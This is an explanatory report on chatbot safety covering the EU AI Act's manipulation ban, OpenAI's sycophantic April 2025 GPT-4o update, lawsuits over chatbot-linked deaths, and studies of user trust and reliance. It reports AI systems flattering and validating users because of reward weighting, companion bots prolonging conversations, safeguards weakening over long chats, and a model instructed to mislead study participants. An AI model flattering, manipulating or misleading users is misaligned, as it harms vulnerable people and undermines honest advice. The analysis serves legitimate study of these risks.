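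Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so the ban can apply even if the developer did not intend that distortion. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025.

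A companion chatbot labelled as entertainment could learn to plead with people who try to log off. Its developer may never have asked for this, but rewarded long conversations, and pleading made them longer. If only the developer's objective mattered, the developer could point out that it never set out to distort anyone's decisions. That would not be enough under Article 5, which also covers effects, and the recitals to the Act add that the provider need not have intended the harm.

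Intent still matters, however, because the word "purposefully" qualifies "manipulative", so a developer could argue that nobody chose the technique on purpose. The next prohibition in Article 5 avoids that argument by omitting "purposefully". It covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. Either provision might cover a chatbot whose pleas keep a 13-year-old up until two in the morning, but only if someone can show that it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

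To prove a breach by effect, a lawyer would therefore have to show how the chatbot affected the user's decision and what the user would have decided without it. The drafters removed the need to prove what the company was aiming at, but they took on most of the difficulties of measuring outcomes.

### From a rule to the model's behaviour

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, may accidentally teach something that conflicts with them, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the circumstances change.

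A chatbot can also be unsafe despite its developer's good intentions if it is trained on unsuitable material. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the FDA's committee how his team developed Therabot, a chatbot meant from the start to provide therapy. The team trained early versions on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but these versions gave unsafe or ineffective responses. The team then had experts write a set of training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy.

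The best-documented failure at a large developer is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in the February 2025 revision of its Model Spec. The Decoder reported at the time that the company wanted them to act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Within days it was clear that the model's responses were aimed at pleasing users. OpenAI said that they not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

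OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). They explain that, late in training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The result depends on which signals are used and how much weight each gets. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

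A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each answer by combining two signals, each between 0 and 1, with a weight *w* on user ratings:

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user rating

In an invented example, a candid answer to the person who wants to stop their tablets scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 with users, while an agreeable answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer has the higher combined score, 0.70 to 0.58. If the weight is 0.4, the agreeable answer does, 0.66 to 0.60. The ranking changes when the weight passes one third. Agreeable answers can therefore come out ahead without anyone wanting a model that flatters users, even though each signal measures something worth having and the developer still publishes a rule against sycophancy on its website.

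The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. It scored well on the standard evaluations, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. The safety evaluations focused on other dangers, and none of the evaluations that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the positive figures over these impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when the figures looked good.

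This account comes from OpenAI, and no outsider has the training data needed to check it. It is fairly credible on the main point because it is an admission against the company's interest. It also shows that two senses of intent can conflict within one company. OpenAI's published rule prohibited flattery, but its training objective rewarded flattery and had more influence on the model.

Conversations also get longer than the ones developers test. In August 2025, on the day a family sued it over their son's death, OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress. *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (News, 2025) reports that the company acknowledged its safety training could become less effective as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might direct someone to a helpline when they first mention suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

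Conversation length would matter even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model handles each message in a delicate conversation correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is about 1% over ten messages and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a thousand. A developer that tests only short exchanges would see the 1% risk, while a person who talks to the chatbot every evening for months faces a risk more like 63%. Weakening safeguards would raise the risk further. Nobody could infer this difference from a rule that the model should *always* respond safely.

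### What the developer knew: Garcia and Raine

What a developer knew matters most in court. Two American lawsuits show how lawyers have tried to apply existing law on dangerous products to chatbots. In a negligence claim, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could foresee. In a strict-liability claim for defective design, they have to show only that the product was defective and caused the injury, not that the company was careless. A claim for failure to warn usually depends on risks that the company knew about or could have discovered.

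In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversation with the app's characters. She alleged that the company had designed the app in ways dangerous to children, had failed to check users' ages properly, and had known of the risks. She also sued Google, alleging that it had helped the company and knew of the dangers from its own earlier work on similar technology.

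In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also allowed the negligence claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app was defective. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided what Character Technologies knew or whether the app's design caused the death.

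Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines base their strict liability claim partly on the argument that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. On that theory, OpenAI's good intentions would be no defence, because the test compares the product with the customer's expectations.

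The negligence claim makes OpenAI's knowledge relevant again. According to Bloomberg Government, the Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. In an amended complaint they went further, alleging that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam died. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. In its defence, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "unauthorized", "unintended" and "unforeseeable" use of ChatGPT.

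Use can be unauthorised because the terms of service prohibit it, and still be easy to foresee. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, which thezvi reviews rule by rule in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included guidance on supporting people who discuss their mental health, so the company had foreseen that users in distress would come. OpenAI might reply that it did not foresee how its safeguards would behave after months of conversation with such a user. It could therefore matter a great deal when OpenAI learned about that weakness. Its public admission came four months after Adam's death, so it does not by itself establish what the company knew beforehand.

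Some related suits rely on intent more directly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four in which families base a negligence claim on a California statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. It is hard to prove that a company did this deliberately when its published rules forbid such encouragement, and it is not obvious that a model can act deliberately. The families may do better with the ordinary standard of reasonable care, which does not require them to prove that anyone intended the result.

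By late 2026 the Raine case had not produced a verdict. National Law Review reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" would affect people's mental health. The preliminary question of whether a chatbot is a product also remained in dispute. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued to a Florida federal court in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one.

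Litigation over social media gives the families some encouragement. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a June 2026 ruling in which a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. The judge distinguished liability for a platform's design from liability for the content on it. That distinction may be harder to draw for a chatbot, because its maker designed the system that writes the content. Meta has said it expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

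### When behaviour departs from intent

The developer's intent still matters after a chatbot has misbehaved, because the same bad answer calls for a different response depending on how it came about. When GPT-4o flattered its users in April 2025, OpenAI had already declared flattery a fault, so it could not easily defend the behaviour as a product choice, and it withdrew the update within days. Another company might build a companion chatbot to flatter people because flattery sells subscriptions. Its transcripts could look much the same, but the company would have no reason of its own to change anything.

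Publishing a rule also lets people measure how far a model departs from it. With its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI released test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but acknowledges that a small part of the difference comes from judging older models by more recent rules. A few examples per rule cannot show how a model behaves after a hundred hours of conversation, but they do let outsiders check whether the company is moving towards its published target.

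A developer's rules can also be used as evidence against it. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medicine that was keeping her alive. According to IBTimes UK, their lawyers point out that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users cannot override, but gives lower authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The lawyers say this shows that OpenAI knew how to build the protection Wan needed. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that she had used a model it has since discontinued. It had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK reported the suit, and the allegations are unproven.

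If the ranking is as the family describes, it is good evidence that OpenAI made a choice, but weaker evidence that the choice was wrong. A firm ban on advice about prescriptions might have protected Wan, but it might also have stopped ChatGPT from warning other people that two of their medicines are dangerous together. Comparing those effects would require finding out what happens to users under each rule.

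Developers are sometimes sued for departing from their stated intentions. On 14 October 2026 eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated actions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare these suits with the states' earlier claims against Meta. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, the central allegation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's safety but made design choices that put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. If the states are right, OpenAI's design decisions reflected different intentions from those it advertised to customers.

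Each failure also changes what a developer knows. Before April 2025, OpenAI could say that it had not expected thumbs-up ratings to have such an effect on its model. It could not say so again after publishing an explanation, and since August 2025 it has also known about the risks of long conversations. Its rules might stay the same throughout, but its response to the next warning would be much better evidence of its intentions than those rules are.

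## Judging safety by whether users trust the chatbot

Judging a chatbot by trust means treating its users' confidence in it as a sign that it is safe. People who use a chatbot every day have evidence about it that its developer may lack. They have seen it get things right and wrong in their own lives, and many still ask it for advice.

Researchers mostly ask whether users' trust in a chatbot is deserved, and few argue that trust alone shows the chatbot is safe. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines terms such as warranted, well-placed and justified trust, all of which describe how a user's trust relates to the system's trustworthiness. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* similarly distinguishes when people will trust an assistant from when they should.

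Companies rely much more freely on approval and repeat use. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, it also publishes trends in how often people use ChatGPT and for how many kinds of task. OpenAI doesn't claim that these figures prove safety. After the GPT-4o update that flattered users, it said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. But at the end of *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it sets itself a test based on its own staff's trust in the product, which is whether they would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

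### Five measures of one user's trust

Researchers and developers measure trust in at least five ways. The most direct is a questionnaire. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) had participants rate twelve statements from 1 to 7 after each task. Some are about suspicion, such as whether the system is deceptive, and others are about confidence, such as whether it is dependable. One is "I am familiar with the system", which someone who distrusts the system could also agree with. Other questionnaires measure narrower kinds of trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) had students rate their trust separately for tasks such as summarising, coding and proofreading. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separated emotional trust, such as feeling secure about relying on the assistant, from trust in its competence.

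Satisfaction ratings are usually a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a preference vote, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Developers can also train their models on these judgements, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings in its GPT-4o update. Continued use is even simpler to measure, since a company only has to count returning users.

The last measure is reliance, which researchers observe in behaviour. The overreliance study logged when people copied and pasted the model's answers. In *Personalized to Persuade*, participants said before and after talking to the chatbot whether they would approve a budget that experts had recommended. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measured reliance through behaviour and, separately, used a four-item questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust chatbots.

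These measures can give different results for the same person. For example, a woman who looks after her elderly father might use a chatbot that is good at drafting letters but poor at drug doses.

| Measure | What she does | Apparent trust |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rates the chatbot 3 out of 7 for reliability, having read that chatbots invent facts | Low |
| Satisfaction rating | Gives a thumbs up to a kind, clear answer about her father's tablets, which is wrong | High |
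| Preference vote | Picks the shorter of two draft letters | Unknown: she may trust both or neither |
| Continued use | Opens the chatbot every weekday | High |
| Reliance | Sends its letters almost unchanged, but rings the pharmacist before changing a dose | High for letters, low for doses |

She can reasonably like the answer about the tablets and still check it. A company that saw only her ratings and visits would conclude that she trusted its medical advice, while a researcher who saw only her questionnaire would wonder why she used the chatbot at all. Her reliance on the advice is the most informative measure for her father's safety, but if the pharmacy were closed, she might follow the advice without trusting it any more.

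### A survey of perceived safety

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, tried to find out what people have in mind when they judge a chatbot safe. In December 2024 they surveyed 123 people in the United States about trust, fairness and risk. They adapted existing questionnaires for trust and fairness and wrote a new one on how likely chatbots were to produce various kinds of bad output. Using factor analysis, which finds sets of questions that people tend to answer alike, they identified eight factors. They also used latent class analysis to sort the participants into three groups by their patterns of answers.

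The table gives average scores from 1 to 5. High scores are favourable for trust and fairness and unfavourable for risk.

| Factor | Everyone (123) | Hesitant Skeptics (37) | Cautious Trusters (42) | Confident Adopters (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: discrimination | 2.16 | 3.15 | 2.06 | 1.43 |
| Risk: unhelpful answers and misinformation | 2.86 | 3.80 | 2.76 | 2.16 |
| Risk: offensive language | 1.69 | 2.29 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
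| Trust: benevolence | 3.24 | 2.50 | 3.54 | 3.58 |
| Trust: low personal risk | 2.80 | 2.14 | 3.02 | 3.14 |
| Trust: reliability | 2.92 | 2.24 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Fairness: decisions and integrity | 3.40 | 2.68 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| Fairness: politeness | 3.88 | 3.32 | 3.88 | 4.34 |

On average, participants neither trusted nor distrusted chatbots. The Cautious Trusters and the Confident Adopters had almost the same trust scores, but the Cautious Trusters thought every kind of bad output was more likely. A survey about trust alone would have merged the two groups.

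Politeness was a separate factor, which is relevant to the worry that people mistake good manners for good advice. Politeness ratings correlated fairly weakly with reliability ratings (0.29) and more strongly with belief in the chatbot's benevolence (0.45). These participants could apparently find a chatbot polite without thinking it dependable. This is only mild evidence, since the politeness score was based on two questions.

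Continued use is also a poor guide to trust. Frequent users in the survey tended to be more trusting, but 41% of the Hesitant Skeptics used chatbots more than once a week, and a quarter of the Confident Adopters used them less often than that. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that convenience may explain why sceptics keep using them.

The researchers describe the work as exploratory, and the sample was small. Five groups fit better on some of their statistics, but they chose three, partly because three were easier to interpret. The questions were about chatbots in general, so someone who trusted them for writing letters but not for medical advice had to give a single answer. Answers to the questions about competence were not consistent enough to combine, so the trust scale has no separate score for how competent people think chatbots are.

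The scale also leaves out malicious uses and the over-reliance that a chatbot's human-like manner can encourage. Tolsdorf and colleagues reasoned that people may not notice how that manner affects them, so researchers would learn little by asking about it. This is sensible for a questionnaire, but it means a chatbot could score well on perceived safety while doing harm that its users cannot perceive.

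### What users know

The best argument for consulting users is that they know things no evaluator sees. The woman in the example knows that her father says he has taken his tablets when he hasn't, and that the council ignored her last letter because it was too polite. An evaluator could rate both of the chatbot's answers excellent without knowing that neither would work for this family. Users can also check some answers better than anyone else. One respondent to the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) used the chatbot only to shorten or rearrange their own writing, and discarded whatever seemed wrong.

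Users also have to trust advice for it to do any good. If the chatbot correctly warns the woman that two of her father's medicines are dangerous together but she dismisses the warning, he is no safer. Some users in the trial by Bean and colleagues ignored correct suggestions, much as the paper-mill operators rejected automation that worked. A developer that improved its chatbot's answers but lost users' trust might help fewer people than before.

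Users may also notice disrespect or intrusion that tests miss. The person who was wary of the 988 crisis line because it had checked their location was objecting to a referral that a test would have counted as correct. In the survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, 35% of the Hesitant Skeptics were not heterosexual, compared with 17% and 16% of the other groups. They may have seen chatbots repeat stereotypes that other users overlooked, or their wariness may have come from experiences unrelated to chatbots. That 35% is only 13 people, and the survey can't show which explanation is right. But a developer that found distrust concentrated in one group would have good reason to investigate, even if its model had passed every test for bias.

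Finally, adults are entitled to decide for themselves which tools to use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that values are personal and that people have to discover their own. They conclude that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's may disempower that person, however well-intentioned it is. An evaluator who does this could also disempower the user. Someone may prefer staying up late with a companion chatbot to spending the evening alone, and a researcher who scores this as lost sleep has made a choice that arguably belongs to the user.

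This argument supports a right to choose, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot is safe. People have a right to climb mountains, for example, even though climbing is dangerous. The right also depends on knowing the risks, and it is weaker when someone else bears them, as the woman's father would if he took a wrong dose that she had trusted.

### Trust in a confident deceiver

The main objection is that people also trust false information when it is presented convincingly. A chatbot that states wrong doses in a calm, fluent and sympathetic way might score higher on every trust measure than one that gives correct doses and says when it is uncertain.

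*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection precise. It defines trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing how trustworthy the system is would change how much people trust it. If a company builds an accurate model with an attractive screen design, and users trust the model because of the design, they would trust it just as much if it became less accurate. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even though the model is trustworthy.

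Asking people whether they trust a chatbot cannot reveal which kind of trust they have. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse at its task.
3. Measure their trust again.

Researchers can estimate how much of users' trust is warranted by changing the model's accuracy and measuring how much their trust changes. In the example, they could ask carers to judge answers about doses for invented patients, secretly replace the model with a less accurate one, and see whether their trust fell. If it didn't, the carers' trust would not be evidence that the doses were safe. Jacovi and colleagues add that the task must involve some risk to the user and some need for help, because trust doesn't arise when nothing can go wrong. This makes a good test difficult to design, since the carers would know that nobody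 was going to take the tablets.

Ratings from real conversations already suggest that this problem arises, though experiments on whether trust follows accuracy can establish how often. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of its chatbot Claude had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, replacing the user's value judgements or taking over personal decisions received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

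Ratings were also above average in conversations with signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that did not reflect their own values. Users who had acted this way had often expressed regret, for example after sending a personal message that the chatbot had written. People therefore seem to penalise harm they recognise, while someone who still believes a false story has no reason to rate the conversation badly. However, the low ratings partly reflect how the researchers selected these cases, since they often identified them by the user's regret.

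These findings are limited because most users never rate anything, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also found that severe cases were rare, and that the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Still, their results are good evidence against treating approval as a measure of safety.

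Continued use has a similar weakness as a measure. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude compulsively, asked it whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed about message limits. If satisfaction were measured by daily return visits, these users would rank among the most satisfied.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Most researchers who take trust seriously therefore argue for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. Lee and See describe three properties that such trust needs.

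*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Suppose that the chatbot drafts a satisfactory letter 90% of the time and gives a correct dose 60% of the time. Trust is more than a forecast, but the share of answers the woman expects to be right is a convenient stand-in:

calibration gap = share she expects to be right − share that is right

If she expects 85% of the doses to be right, the gap is +25 points and she trusts the chatbot too much. If she expects only 50% of the letters to be satisfactory, the gap is −40 points and she is probably writing letters herself that the chatbot could have written well.

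*Resolution* is how much a user's trust changes when the chatbot's capability changes. Suppose an update raises the share of correct doses from 60% to 90%, but the share she expects to be correct rises only from 60% to 65%. Her trust was perfectly calibrated before the update, but it rose only one sixth as much as the chatbot's performance. Poor resolution would be more dangerous if an update made the doses less accurate and her trust hardly fell.

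*Specificity* is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular occasion. Lee and See call the first kind functional. If the woman asks for equal numbers of letters and doses and expects 75% of all answers to be right, her overall expectation is correct. But she overestimates the doses by 15 points and underestimates the letters by 15, and a survey about chatbots in general would not detect these errors. The second kind is temporal. The chatbot may handle her father's usual dose well but fail once his kidneys stop clearing the drug normally, so her trust should fall when his blood tests change, even if the chatbot has not changed.

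Specificity is hard to achieve because users can check some answers more easily than others. The woman can tell that a letter is good by reading it, but a wrong dose looks much like a right one. Lee and See say that people base their trust on a system's performance, how it works and what its designers built it for, and use what they know about one to infer the others. After months of good letters, she may reasonably infer that the chatbot is competent, and then trust what it says about the tablets.

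Some people vary their trust by task. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% of those who used language models said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely when mistakes were acceptable, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". This is prudent, but it isn't quite what Lee and See mean, because a chatbot does not become less accurate when the answer matters more. Another respondent came closer to what Lee and See mean by not trusting ChatGPT with important and complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about.

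The same survey asked how false answers had affected people's trust. Trust was unchanged for 49% of respondents, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. Unchanged trust could indicate poor resolution, or that people had expected errors all along. Some respondents lost confidence only when they saw an example of a false answer in the survey, which suggests that their earlier trust depended on not knowing about the problem.

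Making everyone more suspicious would not necessarily help. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a system is working, though this needs more study.

Calibrated trust is a much better sign of safety than trust alone, but researchers cannot measure it by studying users alone. To say whether the woman trusts the chatbot too much on doses, a researcher needs pharmacists to check how often its doses are right. Even perfect calibration would not make those answers safe. If she knows that four doses in ten are wrong, she can ring the pharmacist, but when she cannot reach one, she has no reliable way to tell which doses are wrong.

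## Do people trust chatbot advice more when it is right?

In experiments that vary the accuracy of advice, people who know something about the subject tend to follow correct advice somewhat more often than wrong advice, but people who know little often follow both equally often. This is worrying because people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not know.

### The user's first answer

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. To measure this, researchers often ask participants to answer a question, show them the advice, and let them answer again. They need the first answer because, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains, someone who ends up with the right answer may have recognised good advice or may have held the same view all along.

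Suppose that a man guesses whether a mole on his back is harmless and then asks a chatbot. There are four possibilities.

| | The chatbot is right | The chatbot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He was right at first | They agree, so his final answer reveals little about his judgement. | If he keeps his answer, he relies on himself appropriately. If he changes it, he over-relies on the chatbot. |
| He was wrong at first | If he changes his answer, he relies on the chatbot appropriately. If he keeps it, he under-relies on the chatbot. | They agree on the wrong answer, so he has no reason to reconsider. |

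Schemmer and colleagues devised two ratios for the cases in which the user and the AI disagree, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses to study biased advice:

share corrected = wrong first answers changed after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

share kept = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose a group of people get right advice 200 times after a wrong first answer, and correct themselves 140 times (70%). They get wrong advice 100 times after a right first answer, and keep their answer 40 times (40%). The two ratios have to be read together, because someone who follows all advice scores 100% and 0%, and someone who ignores it all scores 0% and 100%. Someone who follows 60% of it at random scores about 60% and 40%. In all three cases the ratios add up to 100%, so the sum is a rough test of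 whether people can tell good advice from bad. The group in the example scores 110%, only slightly better than following advice at random.

One objection is that the ratios count some sensible decisions as mistakes. If the man knows nothing about moles and the chatbot is right 95% of the time, he should follow it, but the ratios will count this as over-reliance every time it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people's decisions with the best that anyone could do by combining their own first predictions with the AI's recommendations. If that means following the AI every time, the man did nothing wrong. This is a fairer way to judge him, but he could still be harmed if the chatbot wrongly tells him that a cancerous mole is harmless.

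### When the better-judged assistant is less safe

Users who can tell right answers from wrong ones are not necessarily harmed less than users who can't. Suppose two assistants each give 1,000 answers. Assistant A is right 900 times, and its users follow 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Assistant B is right 950 times, and its users follow all of its answers.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
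|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 855 | 950 |
| Wrong answers followed | 40 | 50 |
| Right answers rejected | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60 | 0 |

A's users show much better judgement, but which assistant is safer depends on what a bad act costs. If a good act is worth 1 point, a bad act costs *c* points, and rejecting an answer changes nothing, the totals are:

A = 855 − 40*c*

B = 950 − 50*c*

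B is better unless the harm from a bad act is more than 9.5 times the benefit of a good one. For the woman who uses a chatbot to draft letters and check her father's tablets, B is probably better for the letters, since a clumsy letter does about as much harm as a good one does good. The harm from a wrong dose could easily be more than 9.5 times the benefit of a right one, so A may be better for the tablets.

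However, rejecting right advice can also be dangerous. Someone with a sudden, severe headache is in as much danger if they ignore advice to call an ambulance as if they follow advice to lie down. If both errors are equally harmful, B is safer however great that harm is, because its users make 50 harmful decisions and A's users make 85. A developer that looked only at how well users tell right advice from wrong would choose A.

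### Learning that a chatbot is wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth or a billiard ball would be smoother if they were the same size. They also rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

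In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to argue for an answer they had chosen, even if it was false. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's initial answer, and the researchers recorded how many participants changed their minds.

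The researchers told the 123 students in Experiment 1 the right answer after each conversation, but did not tell the 128 students in Experiment 2. Both experiments ended with a question that the participant had been unsure about. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned students to be told the right answers or not, and ended with a question that the participant had answered correctly and very confidently. The model always argued for the wrong answer to this last question.

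The table gives the share of participants who adopted the model's answer to the final question after a conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Model had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied much more on a model that had been right, but without feedback the model's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3 the consistently wrong model was even slightly more persuasive, at 48% against 38%, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

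In Experiment 3, 67% of the participants who saw a model with a perfect record gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. Only 33% kept their answer, compared with 79% of those whose model had always been wrong. It was reasonable to trust the model with the perfect record more, but participants could not tell from that record which answer would be the exception. Their trust therefore made them more likely to accept the model's first mistake.

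Even with feedback, 61% of participants in Experiment 1 followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row. Participants had been unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed them by chance, but 61% is significantly higher. After the conversations, these participants rated the model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, although most of them had just followed its advice. Their reliance on it was therefore greater than their ratings suggested.

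In Experiment 2, participants noticed that the always-correct model made fewer errors than the other two, but they relied on all three about equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have been dimly aware of the errors without acting on that awareness. Participants were also poor at telling error from deception. In Experiment 1, those who received feedback thought the consistently wrong model was about as likely to be making mistakes as to be following instructions to mislead them.

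### Telling a true answer from a false one

People might judge correctly whether a model's latest answer is true even if they misjudge the model overall. In Experiment 1, the model was right about the final question for half of the participants and wrong for the other half. Because it always disagreed with them and each question had only two options, the results give both of Schemmer's ratios directly. The results of Experiment 4 also give both ratios directly. In that experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, everyone received feedback, and participants were usually confident about the final question.

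| Advisor | Share corrected | Share kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, participants unsure | 76% | 18% | 94% |
| GPT-5, participants confident | 78% | 37% | 115% |
| Another participant, participants confident | 65% | 67% | 132% |

Participants who were unsure of their answers showed no ability to tell GPT-4.5's right answers from its wrong ones. Those who talked to GPT-5 did a little better, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Only those with human advisors could clearly tell right answers from wrong ones, but Jones and colleagues could not establish that people do this better with humans than with models.

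When the researchers combined conversations with models from all four experiments, they found that true answers had a larger persuasive advantage over false ones among people who were more confident in their first answer. The advantage was only about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident, compared with about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confidence is an unreliable safeguard, however, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, so this figure would probably be lower for everyday questions.

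Conversation may also help people judge an answer. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line hint stating the model's answer. Among those who received no feedback, hints on the first four questions were no more persuasive when true than when false. In full conversations, participants who disagreed with the model adopted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But conversations were more persuasive overall. On the final question, where the model was always wrong, 42% of participants gave in after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint.

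People who resisted a model's false answers without receiving feedback did not become more suspicious of the model. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. If so, people may need an outside authority to confirm an error before they change how they treat the chatbot.

### Human advisors and the limits of a quiz

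People relied on GPT-5 more than on human advisors. Participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time, including questions on which they had agreed with the advisor from the start. When they disagreed with the advisor on the first question, before either advisor had a track record, they switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. This fits the researchers' view that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it when they see mistakes, instead of building trust gradually.

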